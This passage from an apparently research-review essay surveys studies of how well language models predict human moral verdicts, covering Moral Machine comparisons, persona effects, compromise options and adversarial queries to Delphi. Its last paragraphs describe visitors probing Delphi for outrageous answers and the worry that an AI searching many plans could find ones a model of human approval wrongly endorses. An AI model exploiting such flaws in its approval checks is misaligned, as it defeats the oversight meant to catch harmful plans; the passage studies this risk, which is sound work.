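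Other comparisons find similar exaggeration. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' answers to these dilemmas follow people's overall preferences almost without exception, while people are more divided. How well a model agrees with people also depends on the language of the question. In a test on everyday conflicts, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that verdicts from three of four models put more blame on the person telling the story than human judges did. Giving a model a character to play shifted its verdicts, with libertarian left-wing characters the most lenient and authoritarian right-wing ones the harshest. These shifts may reflect real differences between groups, but a particular libertarian may not share the typical libertarian's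 view of the savings default.

### Reflection and deliberate search

All these studies compare predictions with the verdicts people actually give, mostly on cases they can understand in a few seconds. None compares a prediction with what someone concludes after good reflection. Asking people again after two weeks measures whether they give the same answers, since nobody gave them new information or arguments in between. Researchers could test predictions of reflective verdicts by recording a model's predictions, giving participants a month to read and talk about the savings default, and then asking for their verdicts.

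*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added options, such as a compromise, to dilemmas that had offered only two. Both people and models changed their choices and tended to favour the compromise, and they agreed with each other more about the new options than about the original ones. Noticing a better option is part of good reflection, but here both people and models were given the options.

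There is slightly more evidence about cases found by looking for a system's mistakes. Some visitors to Delphi's website tried to make it say something outrageous, and an optimiser might find similar mistakes without being designed to look for them. Jiang and colleagues collected some of these visitors' queries, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. They built a version of Delphi that also checks its verdicts against explicit rules such as "do not kill". It scored 3.7 points higher than the original on the hostile queries and 2 points lower on ordinary cases. They trained a separate version on people's corrections of Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the website, which cut its errors about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

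Those visitors were people typing short sentences for fun. An AI searching through millions of plans could find stranger mistakes, and no study here had an AI search for plans that a model of a person wrongly approves. Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible method can use observations alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If that is right, any model that engineers can train will be wrong about some cases, and they can't tell which ones from a high score on a random sample.
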